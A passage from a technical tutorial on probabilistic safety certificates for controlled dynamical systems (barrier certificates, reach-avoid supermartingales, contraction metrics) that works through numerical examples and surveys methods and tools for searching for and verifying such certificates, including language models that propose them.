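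The union bound of 0.000011 is about a tenth of the 0.00012 from the best barrier certificate in the earlier table. Both use the hyperbolic cosine, but the barrier certificate has one steepness for all states and steps, while the union bound can use the best η for each step. Each step added to the horizon after the twentieth increases the union bound by less than 4 × 10⁻⁸.

Liu and colleagues also print a discrete-time theorem that covers the whole run without a union bound. For a system that multiplies distances by at most L per step, it gives the radius

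Lᵗ σ √((L^(−2T) − 1)/(L^(−2) − 1)) √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)).

For L < 1 this is too small. With T = 1 the formula multiplies the radius by L, but the deviation after one step is the noise w(0), whatever L is. Dividing the radius by L corrects the formula. The error does not affect their separate theorem for contracting systems, which they recommend when L < 1.

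## Choosing a certificate for a given claim

The choice of certificate depends largely on the claim. A barrier certificate suits "the vehicle stays in its lane for 20 steps", a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) suits "the vehicle gets back to the centre before it leaves the lane", and a contraction metric suits "the vehicle stays within 30 centimetres of the planned route".

| Certificate | Claim | Horizon | What the designer must know | Planned path? | Usual reason it is useless |
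|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | The chance of entering the unsafe set is at most α + βH, or zero if the disturbance is limited | H steps, or unlimited if β = 0 | The dynamics, and either a limit on the disturbance or enough of its distribution to compute the expected value of B | No | βH grows past 1 |
| RASM | The system reaches the target before the unsafe set with probability at least p | No deadline, but the claim ends on arrival | The dynamics and the distribution of the disturbance | No | V does not fall everywhere outside the target, often at its edge |
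| Contraction metric | The system stays within a given distance of the planned path | Unlimited for a limited disturbance, finite for Gaussian noise | The Jacobian throughout a region, and the limit or strength of the disturbance | Yes | The tube is wider than the gap between the path and the nearest obstacle |

### How the certificates are related

Žikelić and colleagues point out that a RASM with an empty target and ε = 0 is a stochastic barrier function. Let B = (1−p)V. Then B is at most 1 − p on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its expected value does not rise, so it is a barrier certificate with α = 1 − p and β = 0. Here ε has to be zero because, if V fell in expectation by a fixed amount at every step with no target to stop at, every run would eventually reach the level 1/(1−p), but by the maximal inequality at most a fraction 1 − p of runs can reach it.

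A barrier certificate with β > 0 is also a RASM if the state includes a clock. Let k be the number of steps left, let the target be "k = 0 and still safe", and for a small η > 0 let

V(x, k) = (B(x) + (β + η)k) / (α + (β + η)H).

The numerator falls by at least η on average at each step, because B rises by at most β while the other term falls by β + η. The RASM theorem then gives p = 1 − α − (β + η)H, which approaches the barrier certificate's bound as η shrinks.

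Without an unsafe set, a RASM becomes what *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) calls a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches its target with probability 1. In the running example, 4x² is a ranking supermartingale, so the system eventually reaches |x| ≤ 0.3 with probability 1, though it may enter the unsafe set first.

Splitting a reach-avoid claim into a barrier certificate with β = 0 for the avoiding and a ranking supermartingale for the reaching often fails. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. The barrier certificate has to show that the system stays safe forever, even after it reaches the target, which has probability zero when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded. In one of their test systems, the search found no such pair with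 polynomials of degree 8, 10 or 16, but a condition that requires safety only until arrival proved a success probability of 0.65 at degree 16.

A contraction metric provides a function of two states, the length d(x*, x) of the shortest curve between the planned state and the actual one. As *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) notes, the square of this length falls at a rate of at least 2λ when there is no disturbance, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function. It also gives a barrier. If the disturbance has size at most D, then

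B(x, t) = d(x*(t), x) − √m̄ D/λ

satisfies Ḃ ≤ −λB, which is the permissive barrier condition with κ = λ. The tube is the region where B ≤ 0, and if the unsafe set lies outside it, B is a barrier certificate that moves with the plan. In the running example with |w| ≤ 0.1 and the plan x* = 0, it is the barrier |x| − 0.5 from before. The relation does not work in reverse. The motionless system x(t+1) = x(t) has barrier certificates but does not contract.

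For random noise, Liu and colleagues describe each function M in these proofs as an affine martingale, meaning that its expected rate of change is at most aM + b. A supermartingale has a = b = 0, and a barrier certificate with constant growth has a = 0. The exponential function they use to derive their tube has b = 0 and a > 0.

### Why the bounds for the running example differ

The next table gives upper bounds on the probability of failure. Each row uses one way of measuring the noise, and each column uses one kind of certificate.

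| Function | Barrier, 20 steps | RASM, until arrival | Tube, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (second moment) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Fourth power (fourth moment) | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| Hyperbolic cosine | 0.00012 | 0.0067 | 0.000011 |
| Exponential of the square | 0.0000075 | 0.000058 | 0.000048 |

The last row is new. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) uses the fact that the exponential of a quadratic function has a closed-form expected value under Gaussian noise. For the running example,

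E[exp(c(0.8x + w)²)] = exp(0.64cx²/(1 − 0.02c)) / √(1 − 0.02c), for c < 50.

With c = 16, the barrier certificate exp(16x² − 16) has α = 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 6.7 × 10⁻⁸. For the reach-avoid supermartingale, c = 13 is about the largest value for which the certificate still decreases in expectation at the edge of the target.

Moving down a column improves the bound by a factor of more than 4,000. In the first two rows, the kind of certificate changes it by a factor of 2.5 at most. The third step of the tube calculation shows where the improvement comes from. The unsafe set is then z = 5.2 standard deviations from the planned state, and the bounds on a deviation that large are:

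- second moment, 1/z²: 0.037
- fourth moment, 3/z⁴: 0.0041
- hyperbolic cosine, 2 exp(−z²/2): 0.0000027
- exact probability: 0.0000002

A distribution that occasionally makes enormous jumps can have the same variance as a Gaussian, so a bound based on the second moment has to allow for such jumps. Higher moments rule more of them out. The 26th moment gives a bound of 0.0000019, slightly better than the hyperbolic cosine, so polynomials of high enough degree can do as well. More generally, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that in continuous time, if the true failure probability is strictly below the required threshold from every initial state, some polynomial in state and time certifies that threshold. The theorem assumes a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every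 direction.

The kind of certificate does matter in the third row, where the RASM bound is 600 times the tube's. This is because V has to decrease at the edge of the target, but a steep hyperbolic cosine increases there.

A low-degree polynomial can also fail because it has the wrong shape. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, consider x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t) with standard Gaussian noise. The system starts between 2 and 2.3, must avoid the interval from 1.6 to 1.9, and stops if it leaves the interval from 0 to 3. Polynomials of degree 3, 6 and 10 proved safety probabilities of at least 0.006, 0.108 and 0.389. The system is almost certain to stay safe, since its first step takes it to about 1.15 or lower, and landing in the forbidden interval would need a disturbance of at least nine standard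 deviations. The bounds are weak because the polynomial has to be low where the system starts, high in the forbidden interval just below, and low again where the system lands, which is difficult at low degree.

Knowing the whole distribution does not help if the proof uses it only to bound each disturbance. The running example is safe if every |w| stays below 0.2, but the chance that at least one of 20 disturbances exceeds 0.2 is 0.61. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) proves that such a worst-case tube is never narrower than its probabilistic tube. The worst-case tube is computed as if all the disturbances push in the same direction, whereas independent disturbances partly cancel.

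The three columns give bounds for different events, so the certificate with the smallest number in a row is not necessarily the best. The RASM's 0.000058 covers only the time until arrival, about three steps on average from |x| = 0.5. The other two bounds cover all 20 steps but, unlike the RASM's, do not count a run that never arrives as a failure.

### A robot that follows a plan in wind

Suppose a delivery robot receives a new route every few minutes, and wind pushes it off course by at most 0.3 metres per second. A contraction metric is the natural choice, because one metric covers every feasible route in the region where the designer has proved the contraction inequality. With a barrier certificate, the designer would need to search for a new one whenever the obstacles moved. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) uses a contraction metric this way and adds an adaptive controller to handle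 errors in the model.

If the rate is λ = 1.5 per second and √(m̄/m̲) = 2, the tube's radius is 0.3/1.5 × 2 = 0.4 metres. The planner has to keep the path at least this far plus half the robot's width from every obstacle. The certificate therefore can't prove that the robot will pass safely through a doorway with only 0.3 metres to spare on each side, even if the robot would almost always get through. The designer can then look for a better metric or prove a separate barrier certificate for the doorway.

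The bound based on a limit on the wind is the safer starting point here because it holds however long a gust lasts. A probabilistic tube would be narrower if the wind were independent from one moment to the next, but a real gust carries over from one moment to the next.

### A process that has to reach shutdown

Suppose a designer must show that a chemical reactor will cool to a shutdown state without overheating on the way. The reactor has to reach that state, so the designer needs a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). The guarantee ends once the reactor gets there, which is enough if it then stays shut down.

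A ranking supermartingale is enough to prove that a system reaches its target when there are no unsafe states to avoid on the way. Otherwise, the search for a certificate should include the unsafe set from the start. Žikelić and colleagues tested the alternative of training a ranking supermartingale first and then deriving a safety bound from its values on the unsafe set. For an inverted pendulum, they proved a success probability of at least 47.9% this way and at least 92.1% with a reach-avoid supermartingale.

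An operator will probably also want a deadline. Every RASM provides one, because Cao and colleagues' comparison includes a conversion from a fixed fall to a proportional one. With L = 1/(1−p), a fall of ε from a value of at most L is a fall by at least the fraction ε/L. Outside the target V is also at least ε, since it could not otherwise fall by ε and stay nonnegative. The chance that a run is still going after n steps, with neither arrival nor a crossing of L, is therefore at most

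(1 − ε/L)ⁿ/ε.

For 4x² in the running example, ε = 0.0896 and L = 4, so the bound drops below 1% after 310 steps. The direct calculation for x² in the section on RASMs took only 20 steps, so it is worth looking for the proportional fall directly.

### A plant that has to stay within limits for a year

A barrier certificate fits a plant that must stay within fixed limits, because the claim involves no target to reach and no path to follow. If the disturbances are bounded, a barrier that no disturbance can push the state across guarantees safety for any length of time. With Gaussian noise, the barrier function B must be allowed to grow, and *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) notes that this limits the guarantee to a finite horizon.

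Let the running example be the plant, with one step per minute. A year then has 525,600 steps, and α + βH grows as follows, where a dash marks a bound of 1 or more:

| B(x) | One hour | One day | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| x⁴ | 0.12 | – | – | – |
| cosh(20x)/cosh(20) | 0.00027 | 0.0054 | 0.16 | – |
| exp(16x² − 16) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 0.035 |

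Over a long horizon α hardly matters, so the designer should choose B to make β small. A yearly bound of 1% requires β below 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than a third of the best value in the table. The true probability of failure within a year is about 0.1%, so the plant meets the 1% requirement, but these certificates can't prove it.

The bound from a tube around x* = 0 weakens more slowly as the time horizon grows. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen show that covering T steps instead of one adds only a term of order √log T to the radius. With a failure probability of 1%, the radius in the running example is about 0.68 for 20 steps and 1.01 for a year. The unsafe set begins at 1, so the tube also narrowly misses the requirement, with a bound of 0.016 on the probability of failure over a year.

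Changing the controller helps far more than changing the certificate. Replacing the policy u = −0.2x with u = −0.5x makes the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). The function exp(30x² − 30) then has β = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound for the whole year is 3 × 10⁻⁸. This bound holds only if the actuators can supply the larger corrections and the noise is Gaussian that far into its tails.

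## Searching for a certificate

So far, the certificates for the running example have come from trying a few functions by hand. For a larger system, a program has to do the search. Sum-of-squares programming looks for a polynomial certificate and turns the conditions on it into a convex optimisation problem. A learner-verifier loop trains a neural network on sampled states and corrects it wherever a verifier finds a violation.

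### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. To look for such a sum, list all products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree in a vector m(x). The polynomial r is a sum of squares exactly when

r(x) = m(x)ᵀ W m(x)

for some symmetric matrix W, the Gram matrix, that has no negative eigenvalue. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of W. Finding W is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist.

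For example, take B(x) = x⁴ in the running example and look for the smallest β such that B rises by at most β on average. The polynomial that must not be negative is

B(x) + β − E[B(0.8x + w)] = 0.5904x⁴ − 0.0384x² + β − 0.0003.

With m = (1, x, x²), every Gram matrix has the rows (β − 0.0003, 0, −t), (0, 2t − 0.0384, 0) and (−t, 0, 0.5904), and the solver can choose t. The matrix has no negative eigenvalue if 2t ≥ 0.0384 and 0.5904(β − 0.0003) ≥ t². The smallest β is 0.000924, at t = 0.0192, the same value found earlier by calculus. The polynomial is then a single square, 0.5904(x² − 0.0325)².

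Other conditions apply only on part of the state space. To prove that q(x) ≥ 0 wherever g(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find a sum of squares s(x) such that q − sg is also a sum of squares. For example, the condition B ≥ 1 for |x| ≥ 1 has q = x⁴ − 1 and g = x² − 1. With s = 2, we get q − sg = x⁴ − 1 − 2(x² − 1) = (x² − 1)².

The solver can also choose the coefficients of B, since all these conditions are linear in them. Minimising α + 20β over polynomials of degree four gives approximately

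B(x) = (x² − 0.026)²/0.949,

with a bound of 0.077 instead of the 0.081 from x⁴. No polynomial of degree four gives a smaller bound under these conditions. With several variables that conclusion would be less certain, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and the search misses them.

The problem stops being convex when two unknowns multiply each other. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) uses the continuous-time condition (∂B/∂x)f − λB < 0, where both B and the polynomial λ(x) are unknown. Solving the resulting bilinear matrix inequality is NP-hard in general. Fixing λ makes the problem convex again, but there may be no valid B for that λ. Fixing B also makes it convex, and the solver then only has to test that one candidate.

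The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. A condition of degree eight needs a Gram matrix with 15 rows for two variables and 1,001 rows for ten. In discrete time, the degrees of B and the dynamics multiply. If B has degree four and the dynamics have degree three, the condition has degree twelve, and the Gram matrix for ten variables has 8,008 rows.

The dynamics and the policy also have to be polynomials. A pendulum's equation contains sin x₁, but Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, points out that sin x₁ and cos x₁ can be replaced, without approximation, by two new variables whose squares add up to 1. Treating a neural policy similarly would typically add a variable for every unit in the network, making the Gram matrix far too large.

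### The learner-verifier loop

The loop of Žikelić and colleagues represents both the policy and the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) V as neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Pre-train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. Lay a grid over the state space and collect its points into three training sets: initial states, unsafe states, and states outside the target.
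3. Train V to minimise the loss described below.
4. Call the verifier, which tries to prove the conditions for every state. If it succeeds, return the guarantee.
5. Otherwise, add the counterexamples to the training set for the condition that they violate.
6. Train V and the policy together on the same loss, refine the grid, and go back to step 4.

If time runs out, the algorithm returns "Unknown". The last layer of V can output only positive numbers, so V is nonnegative by construction. The loss has one term for each of the other three conditions:

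- the largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0) over the initial states,
- the largest value of max(1/(1−p) − V(x), 0) over the unsafe states,
- the average of max(V′(x) − V(x) + μ, 0) over the states outside the target, where V′(x) is the mean of V over N simulated next states.

The margin μ in the third term accounts for states between the grid points. A further penalty keeps the networks' Lipschitz constants small so the verifier can use a coarser grid. The policy affects only the third term and its own Lipschitz penalty, so joint training mainly adjusts the policy to make V decrease where it does not yet decrease enough.

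In the running example with p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 on the unsafe set. The candidate 4x² is only 4 at |x| = 1, so the second term of the loss is 6, and training will raise V there. The candidate 16x⁴ makes this term zero. But at the edge of the target it decreases by only 0.0164 on average, compared with 0.0896 for 4x², so μ has to be smaller and the grid finer. For this reason, a higher p tends to make the check take more computation.

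The third training set initially contains every grid point outside the target, including those where V exceeds 1/(1−p). V need not decrease at those points to be a RASM, so the training condition is stricter than the theorem requires.

### The 2023 benchmark

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks: a linear system with two state variables and limited control, an inverted pendulum with added noise, and an agent that must reach a target without hitting two obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. They tried several values of p and reported the highest that the loop certified.

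For comparison, they also ran the two-stage alternative, which trains for reachability alone and derives the safety bound afterwards. In a second experiment, they tried to repair poor policies that had been pre-trained for 20 iterations instead of 100. The loop first trained V with the policy fixed, then trained both together.

| Task | RASM | Reachability alone | Poor policy, fixed | Poor policy, trained jointly |
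|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed | Failed | 80.9% |

Joint training repaired two of the three policies in three or four rounds of the loop. The failures with a fixed policy do not prove that those policies were unsafe, because the loop could have missed a valid certificate. For the linear system, the repaired policy reached a higher certified probability than the one that started with five times as much pre-training. The percentages therefore partly depend on how a particular search went, and with one result per task it is hard to tell how much they would vary between searches.

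Rerunning the loop for each value of p is also wasteful. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2023) instead train the network to minimize the probability bound at the sampled states, and then check the result. When the training also used the model's equations, their bounds on every benchmark were smaller than or comparable to those from an existing search for linear supermartingales.

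### Fossil 2.0

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) is a tool that runs a learner-verifier loop for systems without random disturbances. It handles seven kinds of requirement, including stability, safety and reaching a target safely, and can train a policy at the same time. Edwards et al. tested it on 17 problems with two to eight state variables, running each ten times with different random starting weights.

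At least seven of the ten runs succeeded on every problem, and all ten succeeded on 12 of them. Average times for successful runs ranged from 0.2 seconds to about two minutes. The safety problem with eight variables was the slowest on average and the only one with just seven successful runs. Verification took about three quarters of the time on that problem. Its certificate was a network with linear activations, which can represent only a linear function, so this result gives little indication of how the tool would handle a complicated certificate in eight dimensions.

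### Training with hard constraints

A loss of zero at sampled states does not show that a certificate is valid between them. For stochastic differential equations, *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by dividing the state space into cells and computing bounds on V and its expected rate of change over each cell. The network is trained by gradient descent on a loss that sums the worst violations these bounds allow. Once the loss is zero, the certificate is valid on every cell and needs no separate verification.

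The program regularly splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. According to one of the paper's theorems, the loss of any strictly valid certificate tends to zero as the cells shrink. This needs an extra assumption, because the loss penalises any V that falls more slowly than some fixed minimum rate, and a valid certificate may do so.

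Kong and colleagues tested how the method scales on geometric Brownian motion, a linear system whose noise is proportional to the state. They asked for a success probability of 0.95 and averaged over five runs:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The earlier method of Neustroev and colleagues needed 54 seconds for two variables and ran out of memory at three. It was faster on an inverted pendulum, taking 129 seconds while the new method took 423. The new method also trained policies and certificates together, again for a probability of 0.95. This took about four hours for a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system and 23 hours for a model of the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft. Both systems have three state variables.

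For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues offer a method based on random samples. It adjusts only the last layer of a trained network, which reduces the search to a linear program. With a million samples and ten state variables, it took 94 seconds and gave a success probability of 0.999994. But the method shows only that, with very high confidence, the conditions hold outside a set that contains at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution. That set could contain a resting point outside the target, and a system that settled there would never reach the target. As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, 0.999994 is therefore a guarantee only if the conditions also hold inside that set.

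### Contraction metrics

Preciado applies the loop to contraction metrics for systems without noise or control. The learner writes the metric as M = aI + LᵀL, with a > 0 and a trainable matrix L(x), so M always has positive eigenvalues. It then trains L until the contraction inequality holds with some margin at the sampled states. The number of successful runs out of 20 was:

| System | Form of L | Certified |
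|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 variables | Linear in the state | 19 |
| Damped pendulum, 2 variables | Linear in the state | 19 |
| Polynomial, 2 variables | Neural network with 6 units | 13 |
| Polynomial, 3 variables | Linear in the state | 11 |

With L linear in the state, a round of training and verification for the two-variable polynomial system typically took about one second. The network needed a grid with 16 times as many points, and a round took about 13 seconds.

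Another test used a model of two connected power generators, whose state variables are their differences in rotor angle and speed. All 20 runs succeeded when both variables were limited to ±0.25, typically with less than half a second of training and verification, but none succeeded with limits of ±0.5 or ±0.75.

The neural network was unnecessary even in the successful case. Preciado later found that a constant 2 × 2 matrix proves contraction on the ±0.25 region, and that the constant metric diag(12, 1) does the same for the two-variable polynomial system. It therefore makes sense to start a search with a constant metric, or with a quadratic function for a barrier certificate.

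### Language models that propose certificates

A language model can choose the form of a certificate as well as its coefficients. For a linear system with four state variables, a model in the *BarrierBench* study proposed

B(x) = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25.

The barrier is a sphere of radius 5 around the system's resting point, the kind of choice an engineer would make. The study covers 100 systems with one to eight state variables, 68 of which also need a policy. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 with a single prompt each, and 90 when given examples from similar solved problems and repeated feedback from a verifier. ChatGPT-4o improved from 17 to 46. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

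Feedback also helped in the more recent experiments of Cao and colleagues, though by less. Their method verified 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 for a single proposal without feedback. Their benchmark is also more varied. They collected 233 problems from *BarrierBench* and 15 papers, kept 80 after removing duplicates, close variants and problems outside their scope, and then added 25, mostly to include more systems with five or more variables. Examples from solved problems help more on a benchmark with many similar systems than they would on an unfamiliar system.

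Ren and Zhao fine-tuned a language model to write polynomial barrier certificates, which a sum-of-squares solver then checks. They report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than a purely numerical search. To obtain training data, they worked backwards. They picked a random polynomial B and constructed dynamics for which it is a valid certificate,

f(x) = −∇B(x) + S(x)∇B(x), with Sᵀ = −S.

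The first term makes B decrease, and the second moves the state without changing B. This construction can generate any number of solved examples, but real systems may not resemble them, so a method that succeeds on similar test problems may still fail on real systems.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) gives the language model a narrower task. The forms of the controller and certificate are fixed, the model searches for numerical parameters, and a deterministic checker accepts or rejects each candidate. The study uses random search and genetic algorithms as baselines. These are needed to measure how much the model contributes, because even random guessing can be a sound search when a checker tests every candidate.

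### What a failed search means

A search can fail because the claim is false, because the chosen class of functions contains no certificate for it, or because training missed one that exists. The verifier may also have been unable to confirm a valid candidate. The running example can illustrate these cases with the family V = cosh(ηx)/cosh(η/2), which has a single parameter η:

- For p = 0.99, any η between about 9.2 and 11.9 gives a valid RASM. If a search finds none, the fault lies with the training or the verifier.
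- For p = 0.999, η would have to be at least 13.8, but from about 12 upwards V rises on average at the edge of the target. The claim is true, as the certificate with a step inside the target showed, but this family can't prove it.
- For p = 0.9999999, the claim is false, because about 3.5 in ten million runs from x = 0.5 become unsafe. No certificate of any kind exists.

Testing the claim first usually takes the least effort. If 150 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point fail, a claimed success probability of 0.9 is almost certainly false. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. To reject the third claim above, a tester could simulate 30 million runs, which would produce about ten failures where the claim allows three on average. The reversed barrier conditions of Xue and colleagues give a lower bound on the failure probability, which can also prove a claim false.

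If the claim survives, the next question is why the verifier did not accept the candidates. Cao and colleagues distinguish rejected candidates, which violate a condition at some known state, from unresolved ones, for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a violation. An unresolved candidate may be valid. In the family above, η = 11.9 gives a valid certificate for p = 0.99, but V falls by only 0.0003 at the edge of the target, a decrease that a verifier can easily fail to prove. With η = 10, V falls by 0.0122 there.

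Preciado tested this possibility by keeping the generator model's final candidates unchanged and giving the verifier eight times the budget. In the ±0.5 region, 2 of the 20 candidates then passed, so the original search had already found valid metrics but could not prove they were valid.

Training can also stop too early if it requires a smaller margin than the verifier does. In another of Preciado's experiments, training required a margin of 0.05, but the verifier needed more on a coarse grid, and 19 of 20 runs stalled once the loss reached zero. Raising the training margin to match the verifier's did not help on the coarse grid, because the metrics then varied more steeply and the required margin grew faster than the one the learner could achieve. On a fine grid, the original margin was enough and all 20 runs succeeded.

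When the candidates really are invalid, repeating the search from different random starting weights helps show whether the training was poor or the class of candidates is too weak. A single success proves that the claim is true and that the class is rich enough. On one safety problem, the first version of Fossil succeeded in one run out of ten, and Fossil 2.0 succeeded in all ten with the same network structure, so the earlier failures came from the search procedure.

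A function can minimise the loss without being a valid certificate. To illustrate how to add a certificate to their tool, Edwards and colleagues use a loss for Lyapunov functions that penalises negative values of V and positive values of its rate of change. V = 0 has zero loss but is not a Lyapunov function. Adding a margin to each term rules it out.

If every training run fails, it may be possible to prove that the class being searched contains no valid certificate. In the ±0.75 region of the generator model, for example, the Jacobian has a positive eigenvalue at some states, so no constant metric can work there, though a metric that varies with the state might. In a convex sum-of-squares search, the solver can often prove automatically that no polynomial of the given degree satisfies the conditions. The designer then knows that poor training did not cause the failure and can raise the degree.

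Without such an argument, it helps to weaken the claim until the search succeeds and then strengthen it in small steps. Kong and colleagues suggest training this way, beginning with a low p and initializing each search with the previous certificate. If the policy succeeds in 99.9% of simulations but the search stops at p = 0.95, a richer class of certificates or a better search may close the gap. If the policy succeeds in only 95.5%, the designer should work on the policy instead.

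## Checking a candidate over the whole state space

A search produces a candidate that satisfies its conditions at the sampled states. The verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold at the infinitely many states in between. It usually does this by dividing the state space into finitely many cells and computing, for each cell, a bound that holds at all of its states.

### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

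In the running example, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) V = 4x² falls on average by D(x) = 1.44x² − 0.04. D must be positive for 0.3 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, and by symmetry it is enough to check 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 1. The slope of D on this interval is at most 2.88, so 2.88 is a Lipschitz constant for D there.

We divide the interval into ten cells of width 0.07 and compute D at each midpoint. Every state is within 0.035 of a midpoint, so D can fall at most 2.88 × 0.035 ≈ 0.101 below its value there. The lowest midpoint value is 0.122, at x = 0.335. This is more than 0.101, so D is positive on the whole interval.

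The same check fails with seven cells of width 0.1, because the lowest midpoint value is 0.136 and the check requires 0.144, even though the certificate is still valid. Preciado, who applies this check to contraction metrics, describes it as sound but not complete, meaning that a pass proves the certificate valid but a failure may only mean that the grid is too coarse.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Preciado's program certified 19 metrics on a two-variable system, and their typical margin in the contraction inequality was 0.0057 times the Lipschitz constant. If that ratio held in higher dimensions, a grid covering ±2 in each variable would need the following numbers of points. The figures for two, four and six variables are Preciado's, and the other two follow from the same formula.

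| State variables | Grid points | Time at a billion points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | Under a millisecond |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 days |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 13 years |

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gives a bound for a whole cell without a Lipschitz constant by replacing each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. If a neural network unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between 2 × 0 − 3 × 1 = −3 and 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Interval bound propagation repeats this step for every unit, layer by layer, to get limits on the network's output.

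The limits are often too wide because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable as independent. For x between 0.3 and 0.4, V = 4x² lies between 0.36 and 0.64, and its expected next value, 2.56x² + 0.04, lies between 0.2704 and 0.4496. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives an expected decrease between −0.0896 and 0.3696, which does not prove that V decreases in expectation. The lower limit is negative because it combines the smallest V, at x = 0.3, with the largest expected next value, at x = 0.4. Simplifying the difference to 1.44x² − 0.04 first gives the exact lower limit, 0.0896.

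Neural networks don't allow this simplification, but linear bounds recover much of the lost precision. The verifier bounds each quantity between two straight lines. On the same interval, 4x² is at least 2.8x − 0.49 and the expected next value is at most 1.792x − 0.2672. The fall is therefore at least 1.008x − 0.2228, which is at least 0.0796. The tool α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds of this kind on graphics processors.

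### Branch-and-bound

If the bound for a cell is inconclusive, the verifier can split the cell and try again, a method called branch-and-bound. With plain interval arithmetic and repeated halving, it proves that 4x² falls everywhere on 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 1 using nine intervals. The narrowest intervals, next to the target, are 0.044 wide. The interval next to the unsafe set, where V falls by a wide margin, is 0.175 wide.

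A uniform grid cannot exploit such differences, and adaptive boxes can greatly reduce the computation. Preciado used them to recheck three certified metrics for a two-variable system. The grid had four million points and took about three seconds per metric, while the adaptive check used between 47 and 121 boxes and took at most 0.12 seconds. For a three-variable system, the successful runs typically used about 10,000 boxes. In the worst case, however, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension.

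The final list of boxes is a kind of certificate, because another program can confirm that the boxes cover the region and that the bound holds on each box, without repeating the search for a good division.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for a state that violates the condition. For 4x², the question would be whether some x between 0.3 and 1 satisfies 1.44x² − 0.04 ≤ 0. Cao and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

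- "Unsat" means that no violation exists, so the condition holds.
- "Sat" comes with a state that violates the condition, which the learner can use as a counterexample.
- "δ-sat" means that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution. The original condition may or may not hold.
- A timeout also leaves the condition open.

The solver dReal can return δ-sat because it loosens the problem to allow small numerical errors. Its "unsat" is still a proof, because if the loosened problem has no solution, neither does the original.

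Solvers differ in the functions they accept. In the example with the unit circle as barrier, the condition on the circle contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal needs limits on the variables, but the problem allowed the whole plane. That left cvc5, which timed out. Since the condition concerns only the unit circle, adding the redundant limits |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1 would have made dReal applicable. Such changes are worth trying before concluding that a condition is too hard for a solver, but they are unlikely to be enough for a large neural network, where satisfiability solving scales badly.

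### Averaging over the noise

The conditions for random disturbances contain an expected value, and for most functions V no formula for it exists. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, bound it from above by dividing the noise into cells as well. For each noise cell, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit on V at the next state. The verifier multiplies this limit by the probability of the cell and adds up the results:

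E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ Σ P(w ∈ C) · max V(f(x, π(x), w)) over w ∈ C.

For example, V = 4x² equals 0.36 at x = 0.3, and its true expected next value is 0.2704. If the noise cells are one standard deviation wide, the sum is 0.380, which is above 0.36 and so doesn't prove that V decreases in expectation. With cells half as wide, the sum is 0.322, which is low enough to prove the decrease.

Badings and colleagues assume bounded noise so that finitely many cells can cover it. For Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, the designer can cap V at 1/(1−p), which is 4 here, because the theorem never uses higher values. The chance of a disturbance beyond four standard deviations in either direction is 0.000063, so the two tails add at most 0.00025 to the sum. Both sums above include this contribution.

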